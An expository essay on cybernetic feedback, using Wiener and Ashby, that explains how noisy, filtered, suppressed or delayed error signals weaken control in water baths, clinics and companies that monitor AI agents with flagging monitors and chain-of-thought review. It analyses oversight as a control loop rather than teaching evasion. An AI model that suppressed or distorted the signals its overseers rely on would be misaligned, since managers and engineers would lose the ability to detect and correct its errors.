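# How filtered or suppressed error signals affect control in organisations and monitored AI systems

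## Feedback, error and regulation

Feedback control keeps a quantity near a chosen value. A device or person measures the quantity, works out how far it is from that value and acts to reduce the difference. Thermostats, ships' steering engines and the muscles of a hand reaching for a pencil all work this way. Organisations use a looser version when they collect complaints or accident reports and change their practice in response. All of these depend on information about error. When a thermometer sticks, a nurse decides not to report a wrong dose, or monitoring software discards an alert, the people or machinery that could correct the error have no reason to act, so it continues.

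The general theory of feedback and regulation comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, animals and societies, which took shape in the 1940s and 1950s. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener made the word "cybernetics" from the Greek for steersman, after wartime work on anti-aircraft guns had persuaded him that control and communication were a single problem. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) said he wanted to find the principles for restoring normal function to a sick organism as complex as a human patient.

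### The parts of the loop

A laboratory water bath uses a heater, a thermometer and a thermostat to hold samples at 37 °C. That temperature is the goal, and the thermometer is the sensor. The thermostat compares the reading with the goal, and the difference is the error signal, which is information that the state of a system differs from its goal. The regulator is the part that acts on this signal to keep the water within acceptable limits. Here it is a switch in the thermostat that turns the heater on or off. A disturbance is anything that would push the water out of those limits if the regulator did nothing, such as a draught or an open lid. In Ashby's terms, the water temperature is an essential variable, a quantity that must stay within limits if the system is to survive or do its job.

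Suppose a technician lowers a rack of cold flasks into the tank and the water drops to 35.5 °C. The thermometer reading falls too, and comparing it with the 37 °C target gives an error of 1.5 degrees too cold. The switch closes and the heater warms the water. As the reading rises, the error shrinks, and at 37 °C the error is zero and the switch opens. The same sequence starts the next time a draught cools the water.

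Nothing in this sequence identifies the flasks as the cause. A draught that cooled the water by 1.5 degrees would have produced the same error signal and the same response, which is why one cheap thermostat can deal with disturbances its designer never thought of. But the heater responds to the temperature reading rather than to the water itself, a difference that doesn't matter as long as the reading matches the water's temperature.

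### Actual and expected performance

Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, defined feedback as controlling a machine by its "actual performance rather than its expected performance". He gave the example of a lift, whose outer door should open only if the lift is actually at that floor. If ordering the lift were enough to open the door, a passenger could step into an empty shaft when the lift was delayed.

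Engineers call this closed-loop control, because the result of each action feeds back to influence the next. Open-loop control has no such feedback. A water bath on a timer that heats for ten minutes in every hour, whatever the temperature, is an open-loop system. Wiener's contrasting example was another open-loop system, the figures that dance on top of a music box. They follow a fixed pattern that nothing around them can alter.

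Some algebra shows how much the return path is worth. Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, treated the simplest case, in which every output is proportional to its input. Call the goal X, the strength of the heater A, and the factor by which the sensor multiplies what it measures λ. The heater receives the difference Y between the goal and the measured result:

Y = X − λAY

Solving for the result, AY, gives

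AY = X · A / (1 + λA)

In Wiener's full treatment, A also covers delays, but an ordinary number is enough for a bath whose temperature has settled. In this example, a regulator that supplies heat in proportion to the error replaces the on-off switch. Temperatures are measured in degrees above a room at 20 °C, so the goal X is 17. The sensor passes its readings on unchanged (λ = 1), and each degree of error brings enough heat to hold the water 50 degrees above the room (A = 50). The water settles at 17 × 50/51, or about 16.7 degrees above the room, which is 36.7 °C. It stays slightly below the goal because the regulator supplies no heat when the error is zero.

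If someone leaves the lid off, the water loses heat twice as fast, A falls to 25, and the bath settles at about 36.3 °C. Under open-loop control, with the heater fixed at the power that held exactly 37 °C with the lid on, the same change would halve the rise above room temperature and leave the samples at 28.5 °C. Wiener described this advantage more generally, as feedback making performance less dependent on the load. A fixed setting is simpler and works well enough if it was calculated correctly and conditions don't change, but nothing in the bath would reveal a mistake in the calculation.

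### Negative feedback and purpose

Feedback also has to change the output in the right direction. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) distinguished two senses in which engineers used the word "feedback". In positive feedback, part of the output returns with the same sign as the input and adds to it. If an electrician wired a thermostat backwards, so that warmth switched the heater on, a small rise in temperature would lead to a larger one. In negative feedback, the measured difference between the result and the goal restrains output that would otherwise overshoot the goal. "Positive" and "negative" describe the direction of the effect, not whether it is welcome. An angry complaint that leads a clinic to repair its booking system is part of a negative feedback loop because it reduces an error, whatever the patient's tone.

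A feedback loop built to be negative can behave as a positive one at certain frequencies of oscillation. Rosenblueth and colleagues warned that a correction with too little damping can overshoot the goal and provoke a stronger correction in the other direction, which overshoots by even more.

The 1943 paper's larger aim was to make purpose a respectable scientific idea. Teleology, the explanation of behaviour by its goals, had been discredited because it seemed to need a cause that came later than its effect. Rosenblueth and colleagues dropped that requirement. They called behaviour teleological when it is controlled by the difference between an object's present state and its goal, a difference that exists in the present. By their test, a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism has a purpose of its own, but a clock does not, however useful it is to its owner, because its orderly movement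 does not head towards a final condition. They applied the same account to a person lifting a glass of water, who chooses the result while the individual muscles follow automatically.

The paper proposes that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, yet it also lists purposeful behaviour without feedback. One example is a snake's strike at a frog, which is probably over before a nerve impulse could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles. The weaker claim that some signal from the goal must arrive at some time still holds, because the snake must see the frog before it strikes. But no later sight of the frog can correct the strike, so a signal has to come early enough to change the action.

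The idea grew out of Wiener and Julian Bigelow's wartime work on apparatus to predict where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. They came to think that feedback was extremely important in voluntary movement, and asked Arturo Rosenblueth, a physiologist, whether any illness made patients overshoot an object they reached for and go into uncontrollable swings. He immediately named purpose tremor, which is often associated with injury to the cerebellum. Wiener considered this a most significant confirmation. It was a good prediction, but one matching symptom is weak evidence for a theory of voluntary action, and the paper itself only suggested that the cerebellum controls feedback in movement. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, calls the paper central to the foundation of the field.

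### Filtering, suppression and noise

Noise, filtering and suppression can each affect an error signal on its way to the regulator. Noise is random variation unrelated to the signal's content. Some noise is unavoidable; Wiener gave the example of a telephone line, where the current consists of separate electrons and so always carries a little background disturbance. Filtering is any process that passes on only part of an error signal, for whatever reason. Suppression is filtering that removes a signal because of its content, usually because the sender or the receiver would find it unwelcome.

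The difference is visible when people are part of the water bath's control loop. An attendant reads the thermometer and records the readings in a log, and a supervisor sets the heater from the log. Over a day, the true readings are 34, 35, 36, 37 and 38 °C, so the average is 36 °C, one degree too cold.

- If the thermometer wavers at random by half a degree either way, the log contains noise. An average over many readings will still come out close to the truth.
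- If the attendant is busy and copies only every tenth reading, he is filtering. The supervisor gets less detail and gets it later, but the missing readings are no colder than the ones in the log, unless the cold spells happen to fall between the entries.
- If the attendant leaves out everything below 36 °C, because low readings lead to awkward questions, he is suppressing. The log then holds 36, 37 and 38, which average exactly 37 °C, and the supervisor has no reason to touch the heater.

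More readings cure the noise. They do nothing about the suppression, since the attendant will leave out the new low ones too.

Wiener used two devils to contrast scientific research with war and games, and they also illustrate a difference between noise and suppression. Disorder in nature is like the devil of St Augustine, who is only a measure of human weakness and does not change his methods once someone has worked them out. An opponent is like the devil of the Manichaeans, who bluffs, hides his policy and changes it when he sees that the other side has begun to understand it. Noise is always of the Augustinian kind, but suppression may be of either kind. A software rule that drops every alert containing a certain word will keep dropping them until somebody finds the rule. An attendant who learns that the supervisor has begun to look for gaps in the log can start writing "36" where the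 thermometer shows 34.

Older books sometimes use "filtering" to mean repairing a signal. Wiener designed wave filters to recover a message from the noise around it, using the statistics of both. Ashby's regulator blocks disturbances from reaching the essential variable. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* gives the example of choosing between two water baths after a day of similar disturbances. The better bath is the one whose temperature record gives no information about the heat or cold that reached it. Suppression, by contrast, keeps error signals from reaching the regulator. The two kinds of blocking are easy to confuse because both can produce a flat line on a chart.

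### The loop in a hospital and in an AI company

Wiener applied feedback to loops that include a person as well as to automatic machinery. In *Cybernetics* he described a railway signalman who moves distant switches and signals with levers. The signalman must not assume that they have moved, because a switch may have frozen or snow may have bent a signal arm, so a telltale in the tower shows the actual position of each one. The first edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings* extended the idea to society, criticising forms of social organisation in which all orders come from above and none return.

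A hospital that collects incident reports has a loop of this kind, and so does a company that monitors an AI agent. An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking a series of actions on a computer. The monitor is a person or another program that checks the agent's actions, outputs or reasoning and flags problems.

| Part of the loop | Water bath | Hospital | Company with an AI agent |
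|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Water at 37 °C | Care that does not harm patients | A finished task, within the limits the company allows |
| Sensor | Thermometer | Staff who notice that something went wrong | The monitor, with the logs it reads |
| Error signal | Gap between reading and goal | Incident report | The monitor's flag |
| Regulator | Thermostat switch | Managers with the power to change practice | Engineers, or an automatic rule, with the power to intervene |
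| Action | Heating | New labels, extra staff, a different procedure | Blocking a step, stopping the agent, retraining the model |
| Disturbance | Cold flasks, a draught | Two drugs in similar packaging, an exhausted shift | An ambiguous instruction, a misleading web page |

A thermometer registers every temperature, and the thermostat then compares it with the target. A nurse both observes an event and judges whether it counts as an error, and she reports it only if she thinks it does. An AI monitor that raises flags works the same way, so the people who receive the flags see conclusions rather than the readings behind them.

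Unlike a thermometer, a person who reports errors may also have a stake in the result. A nurse who reports a wrong dose, for example, may be reporting herself or a friend. An AI agent produces some of the evidence used to monitor it when the monitor reads its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before it answers or acts.

A hospital's parts are arranged like those of the bath, and in both the regulator depends on a signal that somebody or something else has to send. But a hospital has no single number for harm, its staff can disagree about whether an event was an error, and months may pass between a report and a new procedure. The algebra of the bath will not predict any of this.

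One of the patients in Wiener's *Cybernetics* shows that control depends on feedback in people as well as machines. He has tabes dorsalis, a late effect of syphilis that damages the part of the spinal cord that receives sensation from the legs. His muscles are strong, and he can move his legs when a doctor tells him to. But he lacks sensory feedback about where his legs are, so he walks uncertainly, with his eyes on the ground, and cannot stand blindfolded. A hospital or an AI company can be in a similar position when its managers or engineers are capable but don't receive accurate information about errors. What happens to control when the error signal is weakened, delayed, withheld or replaced by another signal?

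## Wiener and Ashby on why regulation depends on error

Wiener compared the man with tabes dorsalis to a patient with purpose tremor, the condition Rosenblueth had named. The patient with tremor seems well while sitting still, but when offered a cigarette he repeatedly swings his hand past it, and he spills all the water from a glass before it reaches his mouth. His sense of where his limbs are is intact. Wiener thought that the cerebellum probably adjusts the strength of a movement to sensations from the muscles and joints, and that an injury there can disrupt this adjustment.

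The man with tabes dorsalis gets too little information about his errors, while the man with the tremor gets it but overcorrects. Wiener concluded that the nervous system must both receive reports of what the muscles have done and respond to them by the right amount. In a magazine article adapted from the book, he wrote that excessive feedback is likely to be as serious a handicap as lost feedback.

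Some systems also need more than one error signal. Wiener gave the example of a ship's automatic steering, where a gyrocompass measures the gap between the ship's set course and its actual course. If that gap alone controls how fast the rudder turns, the ship will not stay steady, however strong the feedback. With a second signal, the angle of the rudder, it can hold its course. He thought the body was similar, because the feedback that guides a hand towards a pencil needs support from other feedback that maintains posture and muscle tone.

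### Societies and fast machines

In the last chapter of the first edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener wrote that large societies have surprisingly little homeostasis, the process of keeping internal conditions steady. Small, closely knit communities have more. A villager who keeps cheating his neighbours soon faces public disapproval and eventually has to leave. Powerful people in a large society can escape that correction because wealth protects them from hunger, anonymity from public opinion, and libel laws and ownership of the press from criticism.

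Wiener thought control of the means of communication did the most harm of all these. Newspapers and radio stations that make money drive out those that don't. They belong to a small class of wealthy people and naturally express their owners' opinions. They also offer a route to power, so they attract the people who most want it. As a result, he argued, the members of a large community have less information available in common than those of a small one, and the state is "stupider than most of its components". He did not expect free markets to supply the missing correction either, because in a game with many players, people form coalitions and then betray them, which makes the result unstable.

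Wiener argued this from general observation, without measurements, and his picture of the village is generous, since the pressure that drives out a cheat could also drive out a neighbour who brings unwelcome news. He also distrusted attempts to turn such ideas into an exact social science, because social statistics cover short periods and a study of the stock market is likely to upset it. He thought some of his friends had false hopes about what his book could do for society. Still, he identified a specific way a feedback loop can fail, which is when a channel is owned by the people whose errors it would report.

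By 1960, Wiener was worried about error signals that arrive too late. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he accepted that people can in principle criticise and correct any machine they build, but warned that a machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did it. Programs that learned to play draughts could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play, and their designers no longer effectively understood many of the steps by which the programs reached their moves.

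Wiener's clearest example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt under a mountain of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory runs as designed, and the owner could have stopped it at any time during those six months, but he did not know he should. Wiener's general point was that human action is itself feedback action, so being able to stop a machine does not protect us if the person at the switch doesn't know when to use it. He compared that person to the patient who cannot feel his legs, and added that ataxia, the loss of coordination, can be as much of a deprivation as paralysis.

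### Ashby's argument

Wiener's patients, newspapers and bottles are illustrations, while Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* contains something closer to a proof. Ashby added the environment (T) to the disturbance (D), the regulator (R) and the essential variable (E). The environment is everything the regulator has to take as given. For an automatic pilot, the essential variables are the aircraft's yaw, pitch and roll. Gusts, passengers walking about and uneven engine thrust are disturbances, and the laws of flight belong to the environment. Ashby assumed that somebody or something outside the system has already decided which values of E are acceptable.

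1. The disturbance and the regulator's action both affect the environment, and together they determine the outcome.
2. If the regulator does the same thing whatever happens, differences between disturbances generally pass through to the outcome.
3. To hold the outcome steady, the regulator must therefore vary its action with the disturbance.
4. It can do that only if information about the disturbance reaches it.

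To find out how much the regulator's action has to vary, Ashby turned regulation into a game. D picks a number from 1 to 9. R sees the number and answers with one of three Greek letters. A table that both players can see then gives the outcome. Here is Ashby's table turned on its side:

| R's move | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | f | k | m | b | c | h | j | a | l |
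| β | f | e | k | b | q | h | d | p | n |
| γ | k | f | a | b | c | m | d | j | h |

Ashby built the table so that no single move gives the same outcome against two different disturbances. If R always plays α, the nine disturbances produce nine outcomes, and D has full control. R can do better by varying its moves. For example, it can get k each time by answering 1 with γ, 2 with α and 3 with β. But each of R's three moves can produce a given outcome against only one disturbance, so no outcome can cover more than three of the nine disturbances. R can therefore never reduce the number of outcomes below 9 ÷ 3 = 3.

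Three outcomes is the minimum, but R may not be able to reach it in a particular table. In this table, the fewest outcomes R can achieve is five: k against 1, 2 and 3; b against 4; c against 5; h against 6 and 9; and j against 7 and 8.

Ashby called the number of distinct states something can take its variety. If V stands for the logarithm of that number, the division becomes a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(regulator)

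Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, three moves against nine disturbances leave at least three possible outcomes. In bits (logarithms to base 2), the disturbances have a variety of 3.17 and the moves 1.58, so the outcomes have a variety of at least 1.58. Ashby gave the example of a press photographer whose twenty subjects each need a different exposure and distance. A camera with fewer than twenty settings will spoil some of the pictures.

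Ashby pointed out that the law does not depend on experiment and that no new invention can overturn it, because it is a fact about how letters can fit into a table. Whether a real situation resembles the table is a separate question. He applied the law to Hitler, whose control of Germany was commonly called total, and concluded that this control amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more". He conceded that this conclusion would have to be tested in the future. The figure counts only what one man can do, and anyone testing it would have to decide how to count officials who carried out Hitler's wishes unasked.

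### The regulator as a channel

A regulator has to take in information about the disturbance and pass it on to the environment as action. Ashby concluded that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. He matched this to a theorem about noise in messages by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, which states that a correction channel can remove no more noise than the amount of information it can carry.

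Ashby quantifies the limit in an exercise. A general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His intelligence comes through ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at two bits a letter. That makes 576,000 bits a day against the enemy's 10 million, or less than 6 per cent. Even perfect intelligence would not be enough, because he dictates his orders at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, which comes to only 360,000 bits. A real general would be better off, because many differences between enemy manoeuvres would not change his orders and he would not need to know about them.

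The general in the exercise is limited both in the information he receives and in the orders he can send, and Ashby distinguished these two kinds of restriction. Sensory restriction narrows the channel into the regulator. His examples include a driver behind a rain-covered windscreen, a tabetic patient who cannot feel his feet, and a railway signalman who knows there is fog but cannot tell where his trains are. Motor restriction narrows the channel from the regulator to what it controls, as when a rudder sticks.

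Having more responses available does not make up for lacking the information needed to choose between them. In another of Ashby's exercises, a butler expects one of three guests but doesn't know which. The first drinks only sherry or wine, the second only gin or brandy, and the third only red wine, brandy or sherry. With gin and sherry in the cellar, he can please any of them if he sees who has arrived. If he has to pour the drink before he opens the door, he may get it wrong, and having more bottles of gin and sherry will not help. A hospital manager with the money and authority for any remedy is in the same position if she never receives the incident reports that would help her choose one.

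### Why control by error cannot be perfect

In the game, R sees D's move before responding, but most thermostats can't detect a disturbance in advance. When someone puts a cold flask in a water bath, the regulator gets no information about it until the water temperature begins to drop. Ashby called this regulation by error. Information about the disturbance has to pass through the environment and then the essential variable before it reaches the regulator, which can use only the information that isn't lost along the way.

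Ashby then changed the rules of the game to match, so that R's move must depend on the outcome alone. He pointed out that R cannot regulate at all under this rule. If two different disturbances led to the same outcome, R would have to make the same move against both. But no single move in the table gives the same outcome against two disturbances. So every disturbance must lead to a different outcome, just as it would if R always played α.

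Ashby also gave a simpler argument. A successful regulator keeps the essential variable steady. But if the regulator gets its information through that same variable, it receives less information the steadier the variable is. Perfect regulation would leave the regulator with no information to act on, so a regulator of this kind can only partly succeed.

Taken literally, the changed game would rule out the thermostat. Ashby answered that the states of many real systems lie on a scale from harmless to disastrous, rather than being simply good or fatal. An animal goes through many degrees of thirst before it dies, and if it turns back to water halfway along the scale, it survives with some discomfort. The regulator uses information from small errors to prevent large ones, which Ashby described as the basic theory of simple feedback.

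In the earlier water-bath example, the proportional heater gets its information from a small error. The bath settles about 0.33 degrees below its goal of 37 °C with the lid on and about 0.65 degrees below with it off. The regulator supplies more heat with the lid off only because of that difference of about a third of a degree. If the heater supplied ten times as much heat per degree of error, the two errors would shrink to about 0.03 and 0.07 degrees. The samples would be better protected, but a thermometer accurate only to a tenth of a degree could no longer reliably distinguish the two conditions.

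Engineers can eliminate the lasting shortfall by making the heater respond to the accumulated total of past errors as well as the present one. Ashby's argument still applies, because an error must occur before there is anything to accumulate. Small errors are therefore useful to a system that works this way. A manager who insists on seeing none may stop receiving the information that kept large errors rare.

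*On Controllability of AI* (2020) applies the same argument to the debate over whether people can control advanced AI, quoting a passage that calls a totally successful error-controlled regulator "absurd". The argument rules out perfect control by error alone. How well imperfect control can work depends on how early an error shows and how much harm it does before someone corrects it. Regulation by error gives no protection if the first error is fatal.

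### What happens when bad states look good

*An Introduction to Cybernetics* also describes a regulator, which Ashby called a vetoer, that works with only two signals, "good" and "bad". He supposed that the environment and the regulator are both machines that move from state to state and may come to rest, and that only some of the environment's resting states are acceptable.

The designer builds the regulator so that it always rests when its input is "good" and never rests when its input is "bad". She connects it to the environment so that every acceptable state sends "good" and every other state sends "bad". Two connected machines can be at rest together only if each is at rest under the conditions the other provides, so the whole system can come to rest only in an acceptable state. Until then it keeps moving, perhaps at random. Ashby preferred to call this "hunt and stick" rather than "trial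 and error".

Old telephone exchanges worked the same way. A selector tried each line in turn, received "engaged" or "disengaged" from each, and stopped at the first free one. It needed no information about who was talking to whom.

All this assumes that the signal is accurate. The consequences of an inaccurate signal can be inferred from Ashby's proof but are not part of it. Suppose that some bad states send "good". The regulator still rests only when it receives "good", so the system can now settle in these misreported states as well as in acceptable states that send "good", provided the environment itself will stay there. It still cannot settle in bad states that send "bad". In the telephone exchange, a faulty contact that always shows line 4 as free will stop the selector at line 4 during somebody else's conversation, and nothing will move it on.

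A few misreported states can cause many failures if good states are rare. Suppose a system has 1,000 possible states, of which 10 are acceptable. The regulator tries states at random, each equally likely, until the signal reads "good", and the system then stays in that state. If the signal always reads "good" for 10 of the 990 bad states, it is correct for about 99 per cent of bad states. But the search can end in any of 20 states, and half of those are bad, so half of all searches fail.

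A false "good" ends the search in a bad state only if that state always sends it. If each bad state had a 1 per cent chance of sending "good" at any moment, the system might pause in one of them, but the next signal would almost certainly be "bad" and set it moving again. This random noise would only delay the search. Suppression tends to be consistent, so it can end the search in a bad state. A clinic that keeps changing its booking system until the complaints stop has built a vetoer, and the changes could end with a complaints line that nobody answers.

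### Regulation without an error signal

Ashby gave two examples of protection that doesn't depend on error. A tortoise's shell blocks bites and blows without any information about them. A fencer without armour watches his opponent and parries each thrust before it lands, so his blood volume stays about the same as if there had been no duel. He needs a great deal of information about the disturbance, in this case his opponent's attack, because an error signal would come only after he was wounded.

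In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) called error control "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because it always leaves some variation in the outcome, while a regulator that gets its information directly from the cause of a disturbance could in principle leave none. They gave the example of a cow, whose brain contains a centre that makes the muscles and liver produce more heat when the blood cools. If an experimenter puts a sensitive thermometer in the brain and blows ice-cold air past the animal, the reading rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold, so the centre that responds to error acts only as a reserve.

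A shell also breaks the rule on which the nine-number game depended. Ashby's bound assumes that no single response gives the same outcome against two disturbances, and a shell gives much the same outcome against all of them. He extended the law to cover such cases. If each response can produce the same outcome against as many as k disturbances, then

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − log k − V(regulator)

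With nine disturbances, three responses and k = 3, the minimum number of outcomes drops from three to one. Similarly, the butler needs only two drinks to please all three possible guests, because sherry suits two of them. A feeding tube connector that does not fit an intravenous line gives a hospital this kind of protection, preventing one serious mistake whether or not anybody reports anything.

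The claim that regulation depends on error is too strong as a general statement. Regulation can rely largely on physical barriers and early warning, and must do so where a single error would be fatal. But someone has to foresee a danger to build a barrier against it or watch for its warning signs. A mistake that nobody foresaw will first become visible through its effects. Barriers and warnings can also fail, and if no one checks the result, no one will know whether they worked.

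### Does a good regulator need a model?

A regulator that acts on causes has to respond correctly before it sees the effect, which suggests that it must somehow represent the system it controls. The title of Conant and Ashby's paper states this as a law, and people often quote it as one, but the theorem they prove is weaker.

They considered a set of system states S, a set of regulator actions R and a table that gives an outcome Z for each pair of state and action. They called a regulator optimal if it minimises the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z), which measures how widely the outcomes spread and is zero if the outcome never varies. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator follows a function h from S to R, with one action for each state.

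The proof first shows that all the actions an optimal regulator takes in a given state must lead to the same outcome. If two of them led to different outcomes, shifting some probability towards whichever outcome was already more common would make the distribution more uneven and lower its entropy, so the regulator would not be optimal. It can therefore drop all but one action in each state without loss, which leaves a list that pairs each state with an action.

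Conant and Ashby counted a list that pairs each state of a system with an action as a model of that system, because the regulator's actions are then the system's states "as seen through a mapping". This is a weak sense of "model". A switch that closes below 37 °C and opens above it meets the definition, since it pairs every temperature with an action. If one action suits every state, the list can have the same entry throughout, and the "model" then contains no information about the system.

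Conant and Ashby also admitted that other regulators may do equally well without being models, but dismissed these as "unnecessarily complex". Virgo, Biehl, Baltieri and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, argued that the 1970 proof therefore covers only some good regulators, a point they credited to earlier blog posts. As a replacement, they proposed that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an outside observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as it senses more. This covers every good regulator, but the beliefs may be trivial, and the model depends partly on how the observer describes the agent.

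Other critics object to the theorem's premises. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) calls the theorem inspiring but of little immediate use for neural networks, because its premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) identifies perfect knowledge of the system's state as one such premise.

That premise is the important one when reports are incomplete, because the function h takes the true state of the system as its input, while a manager has only a report. If two states produce the same report, she has to respond to both in the same way, however well she understands the system. Suppose one patient gets a wrong dose because two drugs have similar labels, and another because an exhausted nurse misread a chart. The first case needs new labels and the second needs more staff. If the incident form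 records only "wrong dose", the manager cannot tell which remedy each case needs.

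## What different losses of signal do to a feedback loop

An incident form can leave out the cause of an error. Reports can also understate an error, record it only up to a maximum, arrive late or never arrive. These losses do very different amounts of harm, as a simple numerical example shows.

Suppose a clinic aims to see every patient within ten days. Its error is the number of days by which the actual wait exceeds ten. Rising demand adds a day to the wait each month, and the manager puts on enough extra sessions to take off half of the error in her monthly report:

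next error = present error + 1 − 0.5 × reported error

If the report is accurate, the error settles at 2, where the manager removes one day a month and demand adds one. The error stays above zero for the same reason that the proportional heater left the water bath slightly cool.

The error starts at 2 in every row of the table. The last row adds a busy month that raises the error to 3, because a loop already at rest would otherwise stay there however late its reports were.

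| Loss | What reaches the manager | What the error does | Reported error in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The true figure | Settles at 2 | 2 |
| Attenuation | Half the true figure | Settles at 4 | 2 |
| Offset | The true figure less 5, or zero if that is negative | Settles at 7 | 2 |
| Threshold | Nothing until the error reaches 10 | Cycles between 6 and 10 | 10 every fifth month, otherwise nothing |
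| Ceiling | The true figure, but never more than 1 | Grows by 0.5 a month | 1 |
| One-sided reporting | Good news only | Grows by 1 a month | Nothing |
| Delay | The true figure from three months ago | Swings ever more widely | Swings ever more widely |

### Weakened, capped and missing reports

Attenuation multiplies the error at which a feedback loop settles, while an offset adds a fixed amount to it. Attenuation could come from a supervisor who blames half of every delay on bad luck and leaves that half out of the reports. The manager must still take a day off the wait each month to keep up with demand, and she does that only when the reported error is 2 days, so the real error has to reach 4. An offset could come from a clerk who starts counting each patient's wait five days after the referral arrives, in which case the real error has to reach 7. If demand grew twice as fast, the error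 would hold at 4 days with accurate reports, 8 with halved reports and 9 with the clerk's late count.

In both cases the manager's figures settle at 2, as they would with accurate reports. Her corrections keep the reported wait steady, but patients wait longer than they otherwise would, by two days in one case and five in the other.

A rule that reports delays to the manager only once they reach ten days over target creates a threshold. She does nothing while the error climbs from 6 days to 10, then cuts it by five days at once, and it starts climbing again. A clinic might deliberately choose such a rule to save her time, accepting an average error of 8 days instead of 2.

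A reporting form whose top box is "one day or more over target" puts a ceiling on the error signal. Each month, the manager responds to a report of 1 by taking off half a day, while demand adds a whole day, so the error keeps growing. A higher ceiling can be harmless for years and then slow or prevent recovery from a large disturbance. With a maximum of 3, the error would still settle at 2. If a flu outbreak then pushed it up to 12, the clinic would need 18 months to get it back to 3, compared with four months under full reporting. With a maximum of 2, the error would stay at 12 indefinitely.

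In one-sided reporting, staff send in figures only for months when the clinic met its target. The manager then cuts sessions after a very good month but never adds any after a bad one.

Telling a tolerable loss of signal from a ruinous one can take a long time. After a year, the error is about 7 with the offset and 8 with the ceiling of 1. After five years, it is still 7 with the offset but 32 with the ceiling. The manager's reports are misleading, because the reported error is lowest in the two loops where the wait climbs steadily.

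Attenuation and offsets are also easier to correct. A manager who learned of the supervisor's habit could double every figure, and a manager who learned of the clerk's habit could add five to any figure above zero. But no calculation can recover the true figure from a tick beside "one day or more".

### Late reports

Delay makes this loop unstable. If the health authority publishes waiting times three months late, the manager keeps adding sessions for three months after the wait has returned to its usual level. After the busy month pushes the error to 3, it falls to 0.75, rises to 3.5, falls to about 0.2 and rises to 4.1, with about seven months between each high and the next low. Like Wiener's patient with purpose tremor, the manager overshoots despite having accurate information.

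How strongly a regulator can safely correct depends on how late its information is. The exact limit goes back to Levin and May (1976), in *A note on difference-delay equations*, which appeared in a journal of population biology. Matsunaga, in *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0*, gives the condition for a loop whose reports are k steps late and whose regulator takes off a fraction q of the reported error. Such a loop settles if and only if

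0 < q < 2 cos(kπ / (2k + 1))

The limit on the correction factor is 2 when reports are up to date, 1 when they are one month late, about 0.62 when they are two months late and about 0.445 when they are three months late. The manager's factor of 0.5 is therefore safe with a two-month delay but too strong with a three-month delay.

If she can't get the figures sooner, she can respond less strongly to them. With a factor of 0.25, the swings die away and the error settles at 4. A supervisor who understated every delay by half would steady this loop in the same way. The loop would still perform worse than one with prompt and accurate reports, but correcting the figures without delivering them sooner would bring the swings back.

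### Errors that grow by themselves

In the clinic, demand adds one day to the wait each month, however long the wait already is, so the loop tolerates missing reports. If half the monthly reports go missing at random, the error varies but averages 4 days. Even if only one report in ten arrives, it averages 20 days.

Some errors make themselves worse. A long wait, for example, might lead patients to book appointments they don't yet need, which would make the wait longer. If the error grows by 20 per cent a month unless the manager corrects it, she needs a minimum amount of information to control it at all.

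Suppose she knows only that the error lies within a range ten days wide. A month later, growth has stretched that range to twelve days. Extra sessions move the whole range down without narrowing it, because they take off the same amount whatever the true figure is. Only information about where the error lies can narrow the range. A yes-or-no answer to "is the error in the upper half?" gives her one bit and cuts the range in two. To stop the range from widening over the long run, she needs an average of at least log₂ 1.2, or about 0.26 bits a month. One yes-or-no answer every three months is enough, but one every four months is slightly too few.

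Control engineers call the general result the data-rate theorem. For a linear system with no noise, the channel's minimum capacity is the sum of such logarithms, one for each part of the system that grows by itself. If a second, unrelated error at the clinic grew by 50 per cent a month, it would need another 0.58 bits, for a total of about 0.85. Errors that shrink without help add nothing. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) points out that the minimum depends only on the product of the growth factors, so giving the manager a bigger budget would not lower it. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits Tatikonda and Mitter, among others, with more general versions of the theorem, and Nair and Evans with a counterpart for noisy systems in which the average squared error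 must stay bounded.

Any written report has room for far more than a quarter of a bit a month, so the length of reports is unlikely to limit an organisation. But under the theorem, only information about the error counts. A forty-page monthly report that would read the same whether patients waited twelve days or thirty contributes nothing towards the 0.26 bits.

### How many reports must arrive?

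The data-rate theorem in its basic form assumes that everything sent through the channel arrives. Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, studied what happens when whole readings are lost. They had been building networks of small wireless sensors to track moving targets, and the links kept losing or delaying data. They pointed out that a long delay amounts to a loss, because a controller needs data in time to act on it.

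"Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations" (Sinopoli et al., 2004) examines how missing measurements affect the Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity by combining a prediction with each new measurement. In the paper's model, each measurement arrives independently with probability λ, and the filter relies on its prediction alone when one is missing. The paper proves that, for a quantity that would grow without limit if left alone, the average squared error of the estimate stays bounded when λ is above a critical value but can grow without limit when λ is at or below it.

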